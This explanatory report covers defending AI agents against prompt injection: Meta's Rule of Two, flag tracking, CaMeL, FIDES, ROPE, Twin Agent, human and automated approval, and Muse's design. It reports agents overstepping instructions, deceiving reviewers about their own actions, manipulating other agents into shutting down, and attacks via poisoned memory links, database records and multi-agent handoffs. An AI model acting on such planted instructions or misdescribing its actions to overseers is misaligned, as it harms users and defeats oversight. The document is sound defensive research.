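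The harness also has to cut off everything else running in the agent's sandbox. Before the switch, a hijacked model could start a background program that waits for internal files to appear and then uploads them, and taking away the model's own tools wouldn't stop that program.

### A simple tracking algorithm

A harness can make these switches automatically by keeping three flags, one for each property. The sketch below follows from the reasoning above, and Meta has not published a version of its own.

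1. The developer labels each tool: A if it can bring in untrusted text, B if it reaches private data or a sensitive system, and C if it changes or sends anything. A tool can have several labels, and they may depend on how the agent uses it.
2. A new session starts with all flags off, except those that its starting material turns on. A customer's file in the standing instructions, for example, turns on B.
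3. Before each tool call, the harness adds the call's labels to the flags that are already on.
4. If at least one flag is still off, the harness runs the call. Afterwards it turns C off again, but A and B stay on until it discards the context.
5. If the call would turn on all three flags, the harness blocks it, asks a person to approve it, or starts a new session.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to compare printers, check the remaining equipment budget and email a recommendation to the finance team. Web requests have labels A and C because they bring in text written by strangers and their URLs can carry data out.

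| Tool call | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for printers | On | Off | On | Runs |
| Open three suppliers' pages | On | Off | On | Runs |
| Read the equipment budget | On | On | Off | Runs |
| Open a fourth supplier's page | On | On | On | Blocked |
| Email the recommendation | On | On | On | Waits for approval |

The agent switches from [AC] to [AB] when it reads the budget, though nobody planned the switch. The harness then blocks the agent from opening a fourth supplier's page, because the request could reveal the budget to that supplier.

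If the agent had read the budget first, the harness would have stopped it at the first web search. An agent under this algorithm should therefore finish its public research before it opens anything private.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft study, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of tracking limits an agent. Their simplest design gives the whole context a single label, which can only become more restrictive, and the harness checks that label before each tool call. On the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, no real attack succeeded, but the share of office tasks the agent completed fell from 75% to 37%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%.

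Performance on travel tasks didn't drop, because the policies let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. Some of the other policies were stricter than Meta's rule, so the figures probably overstate how much the three-flag algorithm would reduce performance. Under either approach, though, one email from a stranger restricts everything the agent does afterwards, even if the email is unrelated to the task.

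### Tools that declare their own properties

The algorithm needs accurate labels, and a developer who connects dozens of outside tools may not know what each one does. If tools declared their Rule of Two properties through the Model Context Protocol, as Meta hopes, the harness could check in advance whether the developer's policy allows a call, forbids it or requires approval.

The standard did not include such a declaration when its developers last reported on it, in the spring and summer of 2026. Its existing "open-world" hint does not distinguish property A from property C, because a tool that deals with outsiders may bring in their text, send them data, or both. None of the standard's hints identifies private data.

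In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project listed several proposals that would fill these gaps, including hints for trusted and secret material. GitHub and OpenAI had worked together on labels for trust and sensitivity after they had problems using the standard in their own products. The project also warned against reviewing each hint separately, since a tool's risk depends on how its properties combine with others in the session.

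The Model Context Protocol group that deals with tool hints still listed the trust and sensitivity labels as a draft that spring, and had not decided whether further fixed hints were worth standardising. The group can only make recommendations, so any change to the standard must go through a separate process.

The group has also asked whether labels should apply to a tool's results as well as to the tool. A label on an email tool can indicate only that some messages may come from strangers, so the harness must turn on flag A whenever the agent opens a message. If each result had its own label, the harness could leave the flag off for a message from the company's own accountant. It would still need a reason to trust the label, because a dishonest supplier can mislabel a result as easily as a tool.

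### When a new session inherits old text

A new session clears the flags only if nothing carries over from the old one. If the agent in the printer example saved notes on its web research, a later session that loaded them would start with flag A on. Shared files and summaries can carry text over in the same way. Summarising a malicious page doesn't make its content safe, because the page may have hijacked the model that wrote the summary.

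In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had lasting memory, email accounts and access to chat servers. One researcher persuaded an agent owned by someone else to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document.

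The researcher later added invented holidays, on which the agent was supposed to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. When someone reminded the agent to check the constitution, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It removed people from the server when asked to enforce the bans, and it shared the link with another agent without being told to.

A filter on what the agent saved would have found only a link to a harmless document, because the malicious text came later. A harness therefore has to treat a link in memory as untrusted if an outsider can change the linked content.

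Private data can carry over between sessions as well. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that retrieves one user's budget, stores it in memory, and reveals it to another user in a later session. They argue that marks on sensitive data must persist across sessions. In the three-flag algorithm, this means storing a session's flags with everything it saves, so that any session that loads the material starts with those flags on.

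### Handing work to another agent

Security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute apply the limit to each component rather than the whole session. According to Help Net Security, their September 2026 guidance recommends that no single component combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication. A company might follow this by building one agent that reads the web, another that searches its records and a third that sends messages.

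A limit on components is easier to inspect because each component's tools stay the same from one session to the next. Meta's limit on sessions is more flexible because the same agent can browse the web in one session and handle payroll in another. Both limits have a gap when each agent in a team has its own context window. Each agent is then a separate component running a separate session, so every agent can comply while the team as a whole reads an attacker's text, finds private data and sends it out.

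Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this with a team of three agents. Each used CaMeL, the design in which the planning model never reads outside text. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, and the attack unfolded as follows:

1. The attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.
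2. A database agent fetched the records. Its planning model never saw them, so the instruction had no effect.
3. The coordinating agent had the records summarised, again without showing them to its planning model.
4. It pasted the summary, which still contained the instruction, into a request to a notification agent.
5. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

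Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can pass results to each other freely and any of their tools returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that outside text never changes the team's plan.

Their remedy is to split each request into two channels. One contains instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other contains tool data, which that model can pass on but can't read. The harness rejects any request that puts tool data in the instruction channel.

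They tested the remedy on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the two channels. The benefit over separate protection was small in this test, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, none designed to exploit handoffs.

The drop in task completion depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of tasks without CaMeL, 73.2% with separate protection and 66.0% with the two channels. The older GPT-4.1 completed 78.4%, 38.1% and 24.7%.

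### What information-flow theory adds

Information-flow control is an established theory in computer security for problems of this kind. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records who could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

When an agent combines two documents, their labels combine too. If Ana and Ben may read a budget, and Ben and Carla may read a contract, then only Ben may read a summary of both. But anyone who could have written to either document could have influenced the summary.

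Properties A and B are simplified versions of these labels. Property A records only whether someone untrusted could have influenced what the agent reads, and property B only whether the agent can reach something sensitive. Costa and colleagues describe two policies that a harness could enforce with the full labels:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action or its details.
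- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

A harness that enforces both policies is stricter than Meta's rule in some cases. An [AC] agent that posts a comment after reading a malicious page complies with Meta's rule because it has no private data, but it violates the integrity policy if posting a comment counts as consequential. A [BC] agent that emails the payroll to the wrong employee also complies with Meta's rule but violates the confidentiality policy. The payroll example involves no attacker, so Meta would probably consider it an ordinary agent mistake, which its rule isn't meant to prevent.

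In other cases Meta's rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose an agent has read a malicious web page and a confidential budget, and the user has asked it to send the budget unchanged to the finance director, who is allowed to read it. Because the user chose the file and the recipient, the web page has no influence on the message if the harness carries out the request exactly. But session-wide flags don't record this, so the harness has to stop and ask.

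The natural improvement is to label individual values, such as an email address or the text of a message. CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all track where each value came from. Twin Agent has the same aim but instead limits how much untrusted text can reach the part of the agent that acts.

### CaMeL: plan before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, has a model turn the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything from outside. If the user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of meeting notes, the program fetches the notes, gives them to a second model to summarise, and passes the summary to the email tool. The first model never reads the notes, and the second has no tools.

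The software that runs the program also labels every value. These labels record where the value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. An instruction in the meeting notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy can also stop the summary from going to someone who isn't allowed to read the notes.

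However, the program has to include, in advance, every step the agent might need. If the notes mention an attachment the agent should open, and the program has no step for opening attachments, the agent can't add one. This makes CaMeL a poor fit for open-ended work. *ROPE* reports that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a collection of simulated shopping, software and everyday jobs in which agents often have to change their plans.

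### FIDES: hide what the model doesn't need to read

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, their more advanced design, to reduce the drawbacks of labelling the whole context. The model still chooses one step at a time, but the harness controls how much of each result the model sees. If a result would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores it elsewhere and gives the model only a name for it. The model can use that name to pass the stored result to another tool without reading it.

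Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one:

1. The harness stores the text of the emails and shows the model only their names.
2. The model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether any of the emails requests a meeting. The second model may answer only yes or no.
3. The first model reads the answer, which can hardly contain a prompt injection.
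4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants, and the harness stores these too.
5. The first model passes them to the calendar tool without having read them.

An attacker could still invent a meeting, because the details come from the email, but couldn't make the agent forward the inbox. The yes-or-no limit is part of the design, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

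The policy checks matter as much as hiding the text. When Costa and colleagues turned the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model could still choose to read the stored text. In comparison, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was real.

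FIDES's guarantee covers data the agent sends directly, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices.

### ROPE: check the values that could do harm

*ROPE* lets the model read everything and plan freely, and checks only the details that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that can change or send something, the details that need checking, and where each may normally come from.
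2. For each task, a model reads only trusted material, chiefly the user's request, and adjusts those rules. It also notes any people or services that the user named as sources.
3. As the agent works, the harness records where each piece of text came from, using evidence such as a verified sender address. It ignores anything the text says about its own origin.
4. Before a consequential call, the harness checks that each protected detail appears in full in a source that the rules accept. No model takes part in this check.

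In one test, a user asked the agent to download a document from a link Lily had emailed, summarise it and send her the summary. The request didn't include Lily's address. A competing defense, which plans from the request alone, guessed the address and sent the summary to the wrong place. *ROPE* accepted the real address because the user had named Lily and the address came from her own verified email.

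An attacker can't get a protected detail through by rewording the injection, because the check ignores the meaning of the text. Attackers who adapted their wording to the defense were hardly more successful. However, the attack success rate depends on which model adjusts the rules. It was 0.3% with the strong Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8% with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which relaxed far more of the rules. When the model wasn't allowed to relax any rule, no attacks succeeded with any model, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper models, half as many as with the best configuration.

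### Twin Agent: pass only short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two agents: an Explore Agent that reads untrusted text but can't act, and a Safe Agent that acts but can't read that text. The Explore Agent follows the Safe Agent's progress and can send it a hint before each step. The design is based on the observation that attacks on the best models tend to need long texts, whereas a useful hint can be short. In the programming tests, a hint could have at most 100 characters, and a separate model blocked any that looked like a prompt injection.

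Such a hint is long enough to contain "the date parser ignores time zones", but also "delete the obsolete file utils.py". The design therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible, and Hu and colleagues say it provides no formal guarantee.

The researchers tested this by preparing malicious hints and planting text in bug reports that made the Explore Agent forward them every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks. The Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all tasks. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. Chance evidently played a part, but an attacker who can target thousands of agents can succeed even if each attempt rarely works.

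The boundary in the programming tests was also fairly permissive. The Safe Agent couldn't read the bug report, but it could read the project's code, which Bouras and colleagues would treat as untrusted.

### How the four systems compare

The table shows the main results against fixed attacks. In the last two columns, the first figure is for an agent without the defense and the second is for an agent with it.

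| System | Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Twin Agent | Bug reports with planted attacks | GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0.0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |

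The completion figures for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. On the same measure, tracking a single label for the whole context achieved 41.9%, so labelling individual values recovered some of the lost tasks, but far from all. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the advantage of labelling individual values grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Only the CaMeL row and the first Twin Agent row come from the same experiment. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL fewer retries than usual to save computing time, which they say lowered its completion rate from about 35%. Twin Agent still completed far more tasks, but it did so by letting untrusted text influence the acting agent, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

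None of these systems stops persuasive text from swaying an agent. Qu and colleagues point out that a paper under review can get a better score from an agent that uses CaMeL by including a claim that it is widely admired, without causing any forbidden tool calls. CaMeL also assumes that tools are trustworthy, so a malicious tool can steal data while appearing to do its job.

### Whether products use these systems

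In an August 2026 SC Media article, a writer at the security company Sophos found that no mainstream agent harness used CaMeL or the older pattern behind both CaMeL and FIDES, which uses separate models for planning and reading. The article named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Google and Microsoft, which make some of these products, employ the researchers behind CaMeL and FIDES, so both companies knew of the designs. ROPE and Twin Agent are recent research systems, and their published tests all use simulated tasks.

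Some products use parts of the approach. GitHub's gateway filters text according to a reliable record of who wrote it, and several companies restrict which web addresses an agent can open. These controls check the origin of particular inputs or requests, but they don't track a value through the whole task.

Adoption has likely been slow partly because these systems complete fewer tasks and take preparation to set up. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so developers must document the exact format of every tool's results. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) also criticise CaMeL as expensive and rigid, and FIDES for requiring a fixed set of labels and an additional model. They are promoting a competing system, which learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it. In their tests it blocked 94.3% of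 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so it trades the firm guarantee for convenience.

The drop in task completion may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with two channels on industrial maintenance tasks and found that it reduced GPT-4.1's completion rate by 33 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 8. Until such designs reach ordinary products, a developer can add the three flags to an existing harness without changing the model, though the harness will interrupt the user more often.

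## Supervising an agent that needs all three properties

A customer service agent that reads a complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund needs all three properties in one session. Meta allows this only under supervision, either by a person or by "another reliable means of validation".

A person doesn't have to approve every step. A harness that tracks the three properties can let the agent read the complaint and the order on its own, and hold only the refund for approval. Reviewers make mistakes, so the strength of this protection depends on how often they notice that something is wrong.

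### How an approval works

Suppose the complaint contains an instruction to refund $900 to the attacker's card, and the model follows it.

1. The model writes a request for the refund tool, including the amount and the card number.
2. The harness recognises that this action needs approval and holds the request.
3. The reviewer sees a description of the request. Depending on the product, either the model or the harness writes it.
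4. The reviewer compares the description with what they know, such as the price of the order and the card the customer used.
5. If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the request. If not, it tells the model about the refusal, and the model chooses another step.

The harness has to run exactly the request that the reviewer saw, and get approval again if any detail changes. The scope of each approval also matters. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of the coding agent Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option saves time, but the user doesn't see later actions of that type, even if the agent has since read something malicious.

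A refusal stops one action but leaves the malicious text in the context window, so the agent may try again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent handles refusals from an automated reviewer. The harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to work around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Such a limit matters because every new request gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer suspects an attack, the safest response is to discard the session.

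Some actions can run before the review. In the experiments of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of automated reviewers for coding agents, the harness rolls back any command that the reviewer blocks. This works for changes to files, but a harness cannot roll back a sent email.

### Why the agent shouldn't describe its own actions

An attacker who controls the model also controls any explanation it writes. In the refund example, the model could describe the payment as a routine refund to the customer's card. A reviewer who sees only that description is relying on the model they are supposed to check. The harness holds the actual request, so it can show the reviewer the true amount and card number.

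An approval request can describe an action accurately but omit what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious note from a supplier gets the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

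Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a monitor that runs outside the model. It records every tool call and tracks which data went into each file. When the agent asks for approval, the reviewer sees the user's original instruction, the exact request, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement.

To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

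| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

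Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Stating the consequence didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The study also assumed that the monitor's statements were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead people, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would catch one.

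### How often people catch harmful requests

Meta warns that an agent can follow the rule and still fail because a user is "blindly confirming" a warning. Rebholz considers human approval a solid step but objects that it shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

The largest experiment on this question comes from Anthropic, whose *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

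Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The reviewer caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that the reviewer allowed. Adding the testers' checks to the reviewer's would therefore have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only to 89.6%.

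Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where an accident would not have harmed them, and they might have taken more care with their own files. But the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the artificial environment, which was the same throughout.

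In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software jobs supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

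| Study | Reviewers | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers doing a coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers using four different screens | 6 of 12 | 45.0% to 75.8% |

The catch rate was highest where bad requests were common and reviewing was the participants' only job. Neither condition holds for a person whose assistant encounters a real attack once a year while they are busy with something else. The studies differ in too many other ways for comparing them to establish that rarity explains the gap, but Anthropic's design is the closest of the three to ordinary use.

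Some approvals in Yan's study were not errors. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, participants approved about a third of the overreaching actions. No attacker caused the overreach, so the study measures how well people keep an assistant within its task and is weaker evidence about prompt injection.

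Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the checks off. OpenAI gives this as one reason for automating approvals in Codex, noting that some users move to an unrestricted mode and others write rules that allow almost any command. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A developer whose agent asks for approval too often may end up with the unsupervised agent that Meta's rule forbids.

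Letting users set rules in advance did not solve the problem in Yan's study. Another group chose whether to always allow, never allow or be asked about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action.

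People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect disagreement about how to do the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that people read the plans. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in it, and their own time and fatigue. They also wanted to know whether they could undo an action, which an approval screen could easily show.

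### LlamaFirewall

Meta would like software to do some of this supervision. In April 2025 it released LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of protections for agents that it was already using in its own products.

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that checks incoming text for the explicit tricks common in jailbreaks and prompt injections. It has no information about what the user wanted. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first version targeted a broader range of attacks but raised too many false alarms because it couldn't compare the text with the user's request.

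AlignmentCheck, a larger language model, makes that comparison by checking whether the agent's reasoning and tool calls still serve the user's goal. Suppose a travel agent opens a review page containing an instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to another website. If Prompt Guard detects the instruction, the harness drops the page. If Prompt Guard misses it and the agent starts to summarise the chat, AlignmentCheck should flag this as unrelated to planning a trip, and the harness stops the agent before it sends any data.

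Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten language models. Without protection, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. Prompt Guard cut this to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. With both in place, the agents completed 42.7% of their tasks, down from 47.7%, mostly because of false alarms from AlignmentCheck. All the attacks used the same style of wording, and the researchers warned that Prompt Guard might do worse against other styles.

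*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of injections on AgentDojo, 57.9% in simulated customer service records and 10.4% in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. At the same false-alarm rate, it had caught 97.5% of the direct jailbreaks in Meta's English test in 2025. Liu considers the new figures upper limits because none of the attacks adapted to the detectors.

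Prompt Guard's advantage is that it rarely flags harmless text. At its normal setting, it flagged 0.6% of harmless tool results on AgentDojo and none in the customer service records, whereas some competitors flagged most of them. Liu found that detectors work best on text that resembles their training data. Horizon-Labs' detector, which led on both agent tests, had been trained on tool results with planted instructions. It caught 82.2% and 100% of injections on those tests, but only 37.7% on BIPIA.

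Liu tested a method related to AlignmentCheck, but not AlignmentCheck itself. In this method, a general-purpose model reads the user's request together with one tool result. Two such models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent tests. AlignmentCheck missed most of Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks, which leave the agent's goal unchanged.

### Automated approval in coding agents

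Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most human approvals with a second language model. The harness decides on each action as follows:

1. It allows tools that only read, and edits to files inside the user's project, without a review. The user can inspect and reverse such edits later.
2. For any other action, the reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt.
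3. If the quick check blocks the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. AlignmentCheck, in contrast, reads the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic tried adding the missing text, its reviewer did worse at spotting actions the user had not authorised. Without that text, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

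Anthropic tested the two checks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode practical, because a reviewer that blocks one in twelve harmless actions would constantly interrupt the work. But it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission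 to overwrite the project's history.

The safety company Apollo Research has since attacked the system with artificial examples, and Anthropic improved the reviewer in response, cutting the share of examples it missed from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result shows little about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

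An independent test gave a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks in which the user's intention was clear but the permitted scope was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions across 128 scenarios. Many of these were file edits, which the reviewer doesn't check. The researchers chose ambiguous cases on purpose, so 81% isn't the miss rate in everyday use. But users often give vague instructions, and Anthropic's analysis had found the reviewer weakest at judging what the user had agreed to.

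OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an equivalent for Codex, which keeps the agent in a sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond it. A separate agent decides each request and gives its reasons. If it refuses, the main agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. Claude Code's human users approve a smaller share, 97%, so an approval rate is little help in judging a reviewer unless we also know how many of the requests were harmful.

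An automated reviewer doesn't have to be a language model. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions directly, by comparing its record of the data with the user's restrictions. With one small model, attacked runs that ended in harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But the monitor needs a complete record of what every tool does. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

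### Whether human approval can scale

One argument against human approval is the number of reviewers it would require. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. If 1,000 agents each make 20 requests a day, and a person needs 33 seconds to review each one, as with the best screen in Hossain's study, the company needs about 184 hours of review a day, or 23 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would soon pass 50 requests, the point after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

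A commentary in SC Media concludes that human approval "simply does not scale" and describes companies moving towards having people set policies, monitor agents and handle exceptions. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* similarly recommends that people audit the limits on an agent instead of its individual transactions, because people tend to trust a machine's suggestions over their own judgment. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, told a conference in March 2026 that companies rely least on security controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution for large operations.

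Smith's panel was mainly about defending against cyberattacks, where a slow decision can be as harmful as a wrong one, but even there others disagreed. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx, who thinks most organisations are not mature enough to let AI control their security. Randall Degges of Snyk, another security company, suggested recording an AI system's decisions, having a person review them, and removing the person as agreement approaches 100%. The agreement rate could be badly misleading for approvals. If 97% of requests deserve approval, an AI reviewer that approves everything will agree 97% of the time with a person who always decides correctly, yet it will approve every request that should be rejected.

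A middle position is to reserve human review for the actions that could do the most damage. Help Net Security reports that the AWS and SANS specialists recommend sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the software is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its testers' results. If only 1% of the requests in the example above were high-impact, one person could review them in under two hours.

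Reducing the number of requests isn't enough, though. In a third version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task. The screens described each action neutrally and didn't mention that the model had doubts. Hossain's results suggest that users would have done better if the software had shown them the original request and how the action conflicted with it.

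Meta says it prefers conventional software limits and human approval, while it continues research on oversight agents and LlamaFirewall. It concedes that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for an agent that works in the background. The evidence from 2026 supports software limits better than human approval. Restricting refunds to the original card would stop the attacker in the refund example every time, whereas a tired reviewer probably wouldn't. Where such a limit isn't possible, an automated reviewer appears to catch more than a person reviewing a long series of routine requests.

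Automated review is not yet "reliable" in the sense Meta's exception needs. Meta doesn't say what miss rate would qualify, but even after Anthropic's improvements, automated review would let through 7% of harmful requests. A programmer who can restore yesterday's files may accept that risk, but a company whose agent can send out its payroll should also require approval from a person who is shown where the data came from and where it is going.

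## Meta's Muse agent, which has all three properties

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. It reads email and web pages, connects to its user's private accounts, sends messages and buys things, so it has all three properties. Removing any one of them would defeat much of its purpose. To negotiate a lower phone bill, for example, Muse has to read the phone company's replies, look at the user's account and write back. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* cites an estimate of about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks.

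Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), doesn't mention the Rule of Two, so comparing Muse with the rule is an outside analysis. Meta might classify some of Muse's parts differently. But the design starts from the same premise as the rule. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president in Meta's AI division, writes that Muse will make mistakes however strong its model is, and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Sheasha says Meta therefore planned for attackers who are already influencing the agent, and tried to limit the harm they could do.

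### The parts of Muse

Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser and storage. The machine holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. If an attacker hijacks one person's Muse, the agent can't reach anyone else's data unless it breaks out of the machine.

Meta divides each machine into two areas. The agent works in the "runtime cell", which contains the harness, the user's working files and every program that Muse runs. Muse can have full administrator rights inside the cell, but the rest of the machine treats it as an unprivileged user. More sensitive data and the security services stay outside the cell. Sheasha says the split matters because Meta expects the cell to process untrusted data.

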